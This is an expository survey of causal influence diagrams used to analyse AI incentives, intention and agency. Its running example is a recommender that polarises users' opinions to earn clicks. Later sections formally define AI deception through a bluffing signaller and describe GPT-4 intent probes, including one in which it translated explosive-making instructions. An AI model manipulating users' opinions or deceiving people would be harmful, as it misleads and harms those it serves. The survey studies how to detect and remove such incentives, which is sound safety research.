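$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$$

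A diagram allows an agent to gain from controlling $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility. Without such a path, some optimal policy ignores every observation through which $X$ could have affected utility, so changing $X$ gains nothing. If a path exists and avoids the decision, we can start $X$ at 0 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, so that setting $X$ to 1 raises utility by 1. If the path runs through the decision, we use the coin game again, but now the message is blocked until the agent takes control of $X$ and lets it through.

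The grade predictor would benefit from controlling which school people attend. If they all went to school A, it could predict good grades for everyone and be right 80% of the time instead of 70%. But it has no way to send anyone to school A. Gender has no value of control because the minimal reduction removes the first link of the directed path from gender through the prediction to accuracy.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues used these two quantities to define incentives. An agent had an "observation incentive" wherever there was value of information, and an "intervention incentive" wherever there was value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues replaced these definitions a year later because they included things an agent can't do. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately even if it had no way to do so, and a pilot had an incentive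 to observe the altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Both quantities are still useful for working out what an agent would do with new sensors or new powers. But to predict what it will do with the ones it has, we also need to know what its decision can affect.

The instrumental control incentive adds that condition. It is present on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a situation $\mathrm{pa}^D$ that can occur and an alternative decision $d$ such that

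$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

The nested counterfactual on the left is the one from the discussion of posts and opinions. The agent makes its usual decision, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if changing the first copy changes the expected utility.

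Here the graphical test is whether there is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. If the decision has no path to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every $d$. If $X$ has no path to a utility, its value doesn't affect utility. If the full path exists, we can let every variable on it copy the decision, so that the best choice, 1, gives a utility of 1. Setting $d = 0$ would then give $X$ the value 0 and reduce the utility to 0.

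A change that a policy causes doesn't count if it doesn't affect utility. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), defines a separate "impact incentive" that covers influence whether or not it affects utility.

### The recommender in numbers

Suppose that users start out moderate, that calm posts leave them moderate, and that polarising posts make them extreme. They click with these probabilities:

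| User's opinion after the post | Calm post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Extreme | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Showing calm posts earns 0.5, because the user stays moderate. Showing polarising posts earns 0.8, so the only optimal policy is to polarise. To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we keep the polarising post on the screen but give the user the opinion they would have had after a calm one. The click probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the incentive exists.

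The value of control over opinions, by contrast, is zero. Being able to set opinions directly wouldn't help this system, because its posts already achieve 0.8, the highest number in the table. We therefore can't detect a system's use of its existing influence by measuring how much it would gain from more influence.

The definition also requires only that the two expectations differ, so the agent need not benefit from the influence. Suppose polarising posts drove some users off the site but got so many clicks that the best policy still showed them. The system would then have an instrumental control incentive on users leaving, even though it would do better if they stayed.

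To remove the incentive on opinion, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. For a user who was moderate to begin with, the reward is now 0.5 for a calm post and 0.6 for a polarising one, whatever happens to the user's opinion afterwards. If we repeat the test, the reward is 0.6 with either opinion, so the incentive is gone. This would hold for any numbers, because the new diagram has no path from the changed opinion to the reward. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it will keep looking for posts that suit the user. In this example, it will keep showing polarising posts because their reward is higher, and users will still become extreme, but now as a side effect.

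The redesign works only if the click predictor leaves out the effect of posts on opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggest training it on users who have each seen a single post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another.

### What the arrows can and cannot establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a diagram fails the test for an incentive, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce that incentive. Completeness means that if the diagram passes, at least one choice produces it, so no test that uses only the arrows can be more precise. They say that a diagram that passes "admits" the incentive, which is much weaker than saying that the incentive exists.

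For example, suppose extreme and moderate users both click polarising posts with probability 0.6, and extreme users click calm posts with probability 0.2. Opinion still affects clicks on calm posts, so every arrow in the original diagram remains and the diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the best policy shows polarising posts and earns 0.6 whichever opinion the user holds, so no such incentive exists. A designer whose diagram admits an incentive therefore also needs the numbers to tell whether it exists.

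Completeness was harder to prove than soundness. For value of information, soundness dates from the 1990s. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their criterion, taken literally, would miss the value of the high school to the grade predictor. Also, an open path guarantees only that utility depends on the variable in some distribution, which doesn't show that observing the variable would help the agent. The coin game supplies the missing step. Two other groups found the completeness result independently in 2020.

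Negative results are more useful than positive ones, but their guarantees depend on the incentive. If no path runs from the decision through opinion to the reward, then no policy, optimal or not, can increase the reward by influencing opinion. By contrast, the absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. For example, if good and poor grades were equally likely at one school, a predictor could base its guesses there on gender and still be optimal. Every negative result assumes that the designer has not left an arrow out of the diagram.

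Even with the right diagram, the method does not measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains 0.2 from changing opinions and one that gains 0.001 can have the same diagram, although training is far more likely to find and exploit the larger gain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list other influences on behaviour that an analysis of incentives leaves out, including limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

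Carey, Langlois and colleagues also warn that one variable can act as a proxy for another. Suppose users with extreme opinions also spend longer on the site, and the designers reward the system for time spent by a route that does not involve opinion. The system might then choose the same posts as one that had an incentive to change opinions. An analyst who checked only for an incentive to change opinions would find nothing wrong.

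### Agents that make several decisions

A recommender chooses many posts for each user, but the theorems so far allow only one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that treating the choice of a whole policy as that one decision prevents the analyst from telling which of the agent's choices an incentive belongs to. The analyst can instead study one choice and hold the rules for all the others fixed, but in reality those rules may adapt.

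They show how much this can matter using the actor–critic method of reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score, so under the single-decision test the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as though it were trying to control the state.

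For value of information, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, prove the first complete criterion that covers several decisions. It applies to a single agent whose diagram is soluble, which roughly means that the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To state this precisely, they give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$ that stands for the rule in use there. A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that, for each one,

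$$\Pi^{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}(D^i) \mid \mathrm{Fa}(D^i)$$

Here $\Pi^{<i}$ stands for the earlier rules, $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ for the utilities downstream of the decision, and $\mathrm{Fa}(D^i)$ for the decision and its observations. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always satisfies the condition, and some agents that forget some of it do too.

The test removes links one at a time until no nonrequisite links remain, because removing one link can make another nonrequisite. Suppose an early decision can affect utility only by sending a message to a later decision, which has no use for the message. Once we delete the link that carries the message, the early decision no longer affects any utility, so its own observations have no value either. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph. An observation of a chance variable can have value if and only if its link remains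 in that graph.

The proof of completeness needs more than one coin game because the information may have to pass through other decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues build a separate set of paths for each decision involved and join the sets into what they call a tree of systems.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose a utility depends on two decisions, and the agent can observe the earlier one when it makes the later one. The test keeps the link between them, but the agent gains nothing from the observation because it can fix the best earlier choice in advance and doesn't need to check what it chose.

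Memory of a past decision can be valuable in a diagram that is not soluble. In an example from Carey, Lee and Evans, an agent sees the result of a coin toss when it makes its first decision. It then has to name the result in a second decision, when it can see only its first decision. The agent earns 1 if it uses the first decision to record the result, but only 0.5 on average if it can't see that decision later. The diagram is not soluble because the best rule for the second decision depends on the rule the agent used for the first.

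Lee and Bareinboim published the strongest known test for such diagrams in 2020. Carey, Lee and Evans proved in a 2024 paper that one of its several conditions is necessary, but left open whether all of them are, and so whether the test is complete. An analyst who can't rule out an incentive with the test doesn't know whether the incentive is possible or the test is too weak. This matters for influence as well as information, because when an agent deliberately manipulates something through a series of decisions, each later decision must use what the earlier steps pass on to it. Showing that one of those links has no value therefore rules out the manipulation.

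### Software and larger models

Checking paths by hand soon becomes impractical in a diagram with dozens of variables. PyCID, an open-source Python library, implements causal influence diagrams.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, address a different difficulty with large models, which is how to build them from smaller ones. They extend the structural causal influence model by adding explicit limits on what the agent may choose, such as a budget, and by allowing some variables to have neither a function nor a probability distribution. Another model can supply the values of these open variables, and the two models then share a set of "bridge" variables.

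An analyst can solve the combined model in stages if the later part's decisions and observations d-separate the bridge variables from the later part's utilities. The analyst finds the best policy for the later part at each value of the bridge, then uses the results to solve the earlier part. If each part has 100 possible policies and the bridge has 10 possible values, this takes about 1,100 evaluations instead of 10,000. Repeating such a model each period, with a variable that discounts the future, gives a structural causal decision process.

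These processes can represent agents that don't fit well into the partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of decisions under partial information. Analysts who use that model normally assume the agent updates its beliefs perfectly and remembers whatever matters. Benthall and Lujan instead make memory part of the diagram. In one of their examples, a consumer decides how accurately to remember past income and pays for that accuracy, much as a firm pays for data storage.

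They prove results about solving models, not about incentives, but one of their examples closely resembles the recommender. In it, a consumer enjoys spending less today if they spent a lot yesterday. Savings alone then don't capture how one day affects the next, so yesterday's spending has to be included too. For a recommender that runs day after day, the user's opinion would have to be included, because today's posts affect tomorrow's clicks through it. If the system observes the opinion each day before choosing posts, opinion meets the condition for solving the model in stages. If it has to guess the opinion from past clicks, as most real systems do, a path from opinion to the next day's clicks stays open and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the model may still be solvable in stages, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

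## Telling intended effects from side effects

The redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, no longer has an incentive to change users' opinions. It still polarises them, because it gets a reward of 0.6 for polarising posts and 0.5 for calm ones.

The impact incentive defined by Carey covers by-products like this one. The analyst picks a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as always showing calm posts, and a measure of distance $\delta$ between values of a variable $X$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy $\pi$, some values $\varepsilon$ of the sources of randomness put $X$ further than a threshold $c$ from its baseline value:

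$$\delta(X_\pi(\varepsilon), X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)) > c$$

With calm posts as the baseline, both recommenders have an impact incentive on opinion, but only the one rewarded for actual clicks has an instrumental control incentive on it. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ whenever the decision has a directed path to $X$ and a directed path to some utility, even if the two paths have only the decision in common. This condition holds for nearly everything an agent can affect, so the graphical test rules out very little.

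A designer could instead penalise the impact. If the redesigned system loses 0.2 whenever the user's opinion differs from the baseline, polarising posts earn 0.4, which is less than calm posts earn. But opinion now affects the reward, so the control incentive returns. Carey points out that the system will try to hold opinions near the baseline, which is welcome if the worry is that political content creators are radicalising users, but not if users should be free to change their minds.

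### A counterfactual test of intention

We can tell whether an agent polarises people to get clicks or only as a by-product by asking what it would do if the polarisation were guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay regardless, so he intends to collect the money. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

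Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stated this test for influence diagrams in 2015. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, moved it into structural causal models, and Ward and colleagues refined it. In their version, a "setting" is one assignment of values to all the sources of randomness, and $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ is a set of reference policies that the agent could have followed instead of $\pi$. The agent intentionally causes the value of $X$ in setting $e$ if three conditions hold:

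1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $X$, and for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ a set of settings in which its value is guaranteed. The guaranteed settings for $X$ include $e$.
2. Some alternative $\hat\pi$ in $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ would do at least as well as $\pi$ if, in those settings, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ took the values they have under $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}]$$

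3. The guarantee is minimal. If we drop any variable from $\mathbf{Y}$, or any setting from one of the sets, the inequality fails.

Here $W$ stands for the sets of settings. $\mathbf{Y}$ can contain several variables because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. She would stop donating only if several of them were guaranteed whether or not she donated. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but guaranteeing that too makes no difference, so minimality excludes it from $\mathbf{Y}$.

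Minimality also means that an outcome can be intended relative to $\hat\pi$ only if $\hat\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ when no outcomes are guaranteed. Otherwise, the empty set would satisfy the inequality. Carey therefore states this requirement explicitly.

The settings fix a flaw in the earlier definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent that intends to affect a variable intends whichever of the variable's possible values is best for the agent. So a surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be one the agent can't influence. In their example, a recommender is rewarded for watch time, and its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. If sleep brings the most watch time, the older definition implies that the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the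 user is asleep. Under the newer definition, the recommender can't intend this, because the app would have kept running whatever the recommender showed. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision is an actual cause, in the agent's own model, of every outcome the agent intends.

### The recommender under both objectives

To apply the definition, we have to specify how chance determines clicks. Suppose a whole number from 1 to 10 is picked at random, with each equally likely. A click with probability 0.5 happens if the number is at most 5, a click with probability 0.8 happens if it is at most 8, and so on.

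The system trained on actual clicks shows polarising posts and earns 0.8, while calm posts would earn 0.5. If the user were going to become extreme anyway, calm posts would also earn 0.8, so the inequality holds and the system intends to polarise. But the inequality still holds if the user is guaranteed to become extreme only on draws 6, 7 and 8, since those are the only draws in which a user with an extreme opinion would click on a calm post that they would otherwise ignore. Strictly, then, the system polarises every user but intends to in three cases out of ten.

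Guaranteeing an extreme opinion changes nothing for the redesigned system. Calm posts still earn 0.5, against 0.6 for polarising posts, so the polarisation is a side effect. The system intends the higher predicted click rate.

Suppose the objective is again actual clicks, but extreme users click calm posts with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. Polarising posts still earn 0.8, and would earn 0.6 if the user stayed moderate, so the control incentive remains. But calm posts now do worse with extreme users than with moderate ones, so guaranteeing an extreme opinion, in whichever draws we choose, never raises them above 0.5. Guaranteeing the clicks as well would satisfy the inequality, but so would guaranteeing the clicks alone, so minimality excludes opinion. The system therefore has an incentive to control opinion but does not intend to change it.

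These two versions have the same arrows. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and control incentives share the same graphical test, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility, so distinguishing the two concepts requires the model's numbers.

Carey adds a reversed test, for what he calls subtractive intent. We take the outcome away from the actual policy and see whether the policy's performance falls to the alternative's level. Ward and colleagues' test, which gives the outcome to the alternative, is for what he calls additive intent. With the original numbers, if opinions could not shift, polarising posts would still earn 0.6, against 0.5 for calm ones, so there is no subtractive intent. If moderate users clicked polarising posts with probability 0.4, there would be subtractive intent.

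| Reward and click probabilities | Impact incentive | Control incentive | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks, original numbers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Actual clicks, extreme users click calm posts at 0.4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Actual clicks, moderate users click polarising posts at 0.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predicted clicks of the original user | yes | no | no | no |

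The top row does not give a single answer. The system would have no reason to prefer polarising posts if opinions were going to shift anyway, but it would keep showing them if opinions could not shift at all. A designer who wants to know whether blocking the effect would change the posts needs the subtractive test.

Lawyers distinguish direct intent from indirect intent, which extends to almost certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the deaths on board. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent, so under their definition a recommender system could predictably polarise its users for years without intending to. Neither kind of intent settles whether the system, or whoever deployed it, is to blame.

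### Deception

Ward, Toni and colleagues used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ falsely believes the proposition, and $S$ does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false.

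One example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's type, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for acting according to its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat, so the target wrongly believes that a weak signaller is strong. The signaller averages 2.9 this way. An honest signaller would retreat when weak and be attacked, averaging 2.8. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the signaller would do better by being honest, earning 3. Preventing the attack is therefore an intended effect of the bluff.

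The remaining condition is that the signaller does not itself believe the falsehood. This condition holds because the signaller, despite having observed its own strength, defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength. The condition excludes sincere mistakes, but it doesn't require the deceiver to recognise the falsehood.

Sahbane and colleagues then trained signallers in this war game and in a betting game, where the signaller can earn only by influencing the target's bet. Cutting the path from signaller to target during training produced the best honest policy in the war game, but left the signaller with nothing to learn in the betting game. Training with a "shield" that rejected any policy failing the deception test produced the best honest policy in both. The shield checked every possible setting, which they warn may be infeasible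 outside toy games.

### Early tests on trained systems

Nobody can read a trained network's utility function from its weights, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed, with the same minimality conditions. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and keeps its policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption matters for our recommender because both kinds of post earn 0.8 once an extreme opinion is guaranteed. A system that broke this tie by keeping its policy would look as if it had never intended to polarise.

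The behavioural definition has been applied to an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. In earlier experiments, when the coin was placed directly in front of the agent, it ran on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course instead.

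Ward and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

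These are single conversations, and one of them is hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach this. Or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case it may have. The test is valid only if the added sentence fixes the outcome and does nothing else, but a sentence in a prompt can also supply information and change the model's goals.

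### How much depends on the analyst

Some effects are hard to separate from the intended one, even in a formal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. Whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and reply that intention depends on the model and that the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine the hit without the death.

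That reply is harder to accept in their example of a student who studies for good grades, which will also get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, and studying at −1. If good grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too and have no reason to study, so grades alone satisfy the test. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. Under the definition, she therefore does not intend to get the job, even though it would have been reason enough to study. They can restore the expected answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. Ward and colleagues keep the same inequality and minimality condition, so their definition has the same problem.

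Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the agent's choice is compared with. The original recommender intends to polarise users if the alternative is showing calm posts, but not if the alternative is a blank page, because even a user with extreme views would have nothing to click on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who picks a programme supporting 5 schools and 4 clinics over one supporting 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1. If the second programme is among the alternatives, guaranteeing support for 5 schools whichever programme he picks would be enough to make him switch to it, so he intends to support only the schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

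They recommend comparing an action with the default, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. This makes sense for assigning blame, but two auditors with different moral expectations can then disagree about what a system intends even when they agree on everything it would do.

With the settings that Ward and colleagues added, the result also depends on which draws produce the clicks. Suppose that, in the version where extreme users click calm posts with probability 0.4, those clicks happen on draws 7 to 10 instead of 1 to 4. Every click probability is unchanged, but guaranteeing an extreme opinion on three of those draws raises calm posts from 0.5 to 0.8, so the system now counts as intending to polarise. No experiment can decide between the two models, because nobody can show the same user both posts under the same draw. The older test, which fixes the variable in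 all settings at once, gives the same answer for both models.

The original definition refers to the agent's own model of the world. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man on his way to murder his uncle is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He caused the death he wanted without intending to cause it that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The behavioural definition avoids inspecting beliefs only by assuming that the agent's model matches the observer's. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

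Later writers have not agreed on a definition of intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists this work among recent attempts and still calls a consensus definition an open problem. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the legal theorist Antony Duff's account, in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require comparing alternatives or planning explicitly, so a system trained by reward might qualify, though the paper admits that it may be stretching the word "belief". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition of Ward and colleagues but assesses intent at the level of design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. By that standard, the polarisation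 caused by the redesigned recommender is still unintentional, but so is any outcome that a trained system has learned to pursue but was not designed to cause.

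## Testing whether a policy adapts to changes in its effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. They motivate this definition by comparing a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe with a firm that sets the most profitable price. The rock would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe, and water would flow past it, whereas the firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition turns the philosopher Daniel Dennett's earlier description of agents as systems moved by reasons into something an experimenter could check.

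It also gives a test of influence, in which we change the link between action and outcome, such as the effect of posts on opinions, and check whether the policy changes once the agent has learned of this. The test for intention instead holds an outcome fixed whatever the agent does. Kenton and colleagues argue that a system is systematically trying to influence a variable only if it would adapt to such a change, and that its influence is otherwise incidental.

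### Mechanism variables

In the mouse's diagram, $D \to X \to U$, the functions relating the variables encode how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually lies, but no node represents these facts. To add them to the graph, Kenton and colleagues give every variable $V$ an extra parent, the mechanism variable $\tilde{V}$, which specifies how $V$ depends on its other parents. For the mouse, $\tilde{X}$ is the probability that it keeps its footing, $\tilde{U}$ is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. They call the original variables "object-level" variables and the enlarged graph a mechanised causal graph.

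The new graph can also have arrows between mechanisms. An arrow $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ means that the mouse's rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. Dawid did not study such arrows in earlier work with parameter nodes. The object-level graph must still be acyclic, but the mechanisms can form a cycle because two agents can each choose a rule in response to the other's.

Repeated episodes illustrate the difference between the two levels. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times, and the mouse learns only from earlier episodes. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in nine episodes out of ten and keeps doing so, the mouse has time to learn the new odds. This is an intervention on the mechanism $\tilde{U}$. If the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then changes the odds for a single episode, the mouse runs right as usual and has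 only a 0.30 chance of eating. This is an object-level intervention. The experimenter can measure the mouse's decision rule by watching many episodes after learning has settled down. With people, it is often enough to tell them about the change.

Kenton and colleagues show in an appendix how learning produces arrows between mechanisms. In their example, an algorithm plays a gambling machine for two rounds, choosing an arm $X$ and receiving a reward $U$ each time. Its rule for choosing an arm in the second round depends on which arm it pulled in the first and what it won. If we leave the first round's arm and reward out of the graph, the path through the reward becomes a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the second-round rule. Merging each mechanism's two copies gives a mechanised graph with the arrow $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{X}$.

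### Moving the cheese and reversing the ice

Let $p$ be the probability that the mouse keeps its footing and $q$ the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right then beats going left by

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, the advantage of going right is 0.40, as computed earlier. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the advantage becomes −0.40 and the best choice is left. If only the ice changes, so that the mouse slips three times in four, the best choice is also left. If both change, the best choice is right. The decision rule therefore responds to both mechanisms, so the graph has arrows from $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

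The size of the change matters. If $q$ falls only to 0.6, going right is still better by 0.10, and gritting the ice doesn't change the best choice either. An experimenter who tried only such changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignored the cheese and the ice.

We also want to show that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means of getting it. To test this, the experimenter cuts the link from position to cheese, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to feed the mouse, wherever the mouse ends up. Reversing the ice now gives the mouse no reason to change its rule, so the ice mattered only because the mouse's position affected whether it got cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to $\tilde{U}$ can't depend on them.

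Kenton and colleagues call an arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ between mechanisms terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has cut the effects of $W$ on its children.
- $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter has cut the effects of $V$ on its children.

The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ fails the condition about the effects of $W$, as the coin toss showed. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ meets both conditions, because a mouse whose choice had no effect on where it landed would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The condition about the effects of $V$ excludes mechanisms that change for reasons other than their consequences. If engineers refit a click predictor to new data every week, its predictions will change with users' habits even if nobody uses the predictions. All these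 cuts must last across episodes so that the agent can learn about them.

### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into three algorithms. Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph from experimental results. To check for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter holds every variable except $W$ and $V$ fixed, sets $W$ to two different values in turn, and compares the resulting distributions of $V$. If the distributions differ for at least one pair of values of $W$ and one setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws the arrow. The mouse's graph has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are thirty ordered pairs to check. The algorithm reports an error if an arrow runs from an object-level variable into a mechanism, or if a variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism. Finally, it checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

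Algorithm 2 converts the mechanised graph into a diagram with decisions and utilities. A variable becomes a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. For the mouse example, this recovers the original diagram. A causal chain with no agent has no arrows between mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no decisions and leaves the chain unchanged.

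Algorithm 3 goes the other way, from the diagram to the mechanised graph. It needs to work out which mechanisms matter to a decision rule, and for this it uses a test that Koller and Milch devised for games. Give $V$ an imaginary extra parent $\hat{V}$, and let $\mathbf{U}^D$ stand for the agent's utilities downstream of $D$. The algorithm draws the arrow $\tilde{V} \to \tilde{D}$ if

$$\hat{V} \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}$$

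In words, knowing how $V$ works has to provide information about the agent's utility beyond what the agent's observations and decision provide. The arrow is terminal if $V$ is one of the agent's utilities and there is a directed path from $D$ to $V$ that doesn't pass through any of the agent's other utilities.

An experimenter running this test has to compare the mouse's rules, meaning what it would do after each observation, and not just how often it goes left. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses. Its best rule is then to head for the cheese, whether the cheese is on the right nine times in ten or one time in ten. Moving the cheese changes what the mouse does but not its rule, so the mechanised graph has no arrow from the cheese's usual location to the rule, although the rule still responds to the ice.

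Separating rules from observations also clarified an older diagram. Langlois and Everitt had modelled an agent whose actions a human sometimes overrides, and had drawn an arrow from the override to the agent's policy, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the agent's decision rule responds to the mechanism that governs overriding, but the agent does not observe the override itself.

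### The recommender under changed effects

The adaptation test is easiest to compare with the earlier tests using the recommender example. In the original version, moderate users click calm posts with probability 0.5 and polarising posts with probability 0.6, and extreme users click either with probability 0.8. The table shows each post's reward and which post is best in three cases: posts affect opinions as usual, posts have no effect on opinions, and the effects are swapped so that calm posts make users extreme and polarising posts leave them moderate.

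| Reward and click probabilities | Usual effects | No effect on opinions | Effects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks, original numbers | polarising, 0.8 against 0.5 | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 | calm, 0.8 against 0.6 |
| Actual clicks, extreme users click calm posts at 0.4 | polarising, 0.8 against 0.5 | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 | polarising, 0.6 against 0.4 |
| Actual clicks, moderate users click polarising posts at 0.4 | polarising, 0.8 against 0.5 | calm, 0.5 against 0.4 | calm, 0.8 against 0.4 |
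| Predicted clicks of the original user | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 | polarising, 0.6 against 0.5 |

With the original numbers, the system would behave the same if an engineer simply stopped posts from changing opinions. It adapts only when the effects are swapped, so it passes the test, but a tester would discover this only by trying the swap. The system rewarded for predicted clicks never adapts, as long as nobody refits its click predictor to users' later behavior.

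When extreme users click calm posts at a rate of 0.4, the system has a control incentive on opinion but fails the adaptation test. No change in how posts affect opinions could make it switch to calm posts, because all users click polarising posts at a rate of at least 0.6 and calm posts at no more than 0.5. Whether that counts as trying to polarise people is partly a matter of definition. The adaptation test is the relevant one for a designer who hopes to change which posts the system shows by changing how users react to them.

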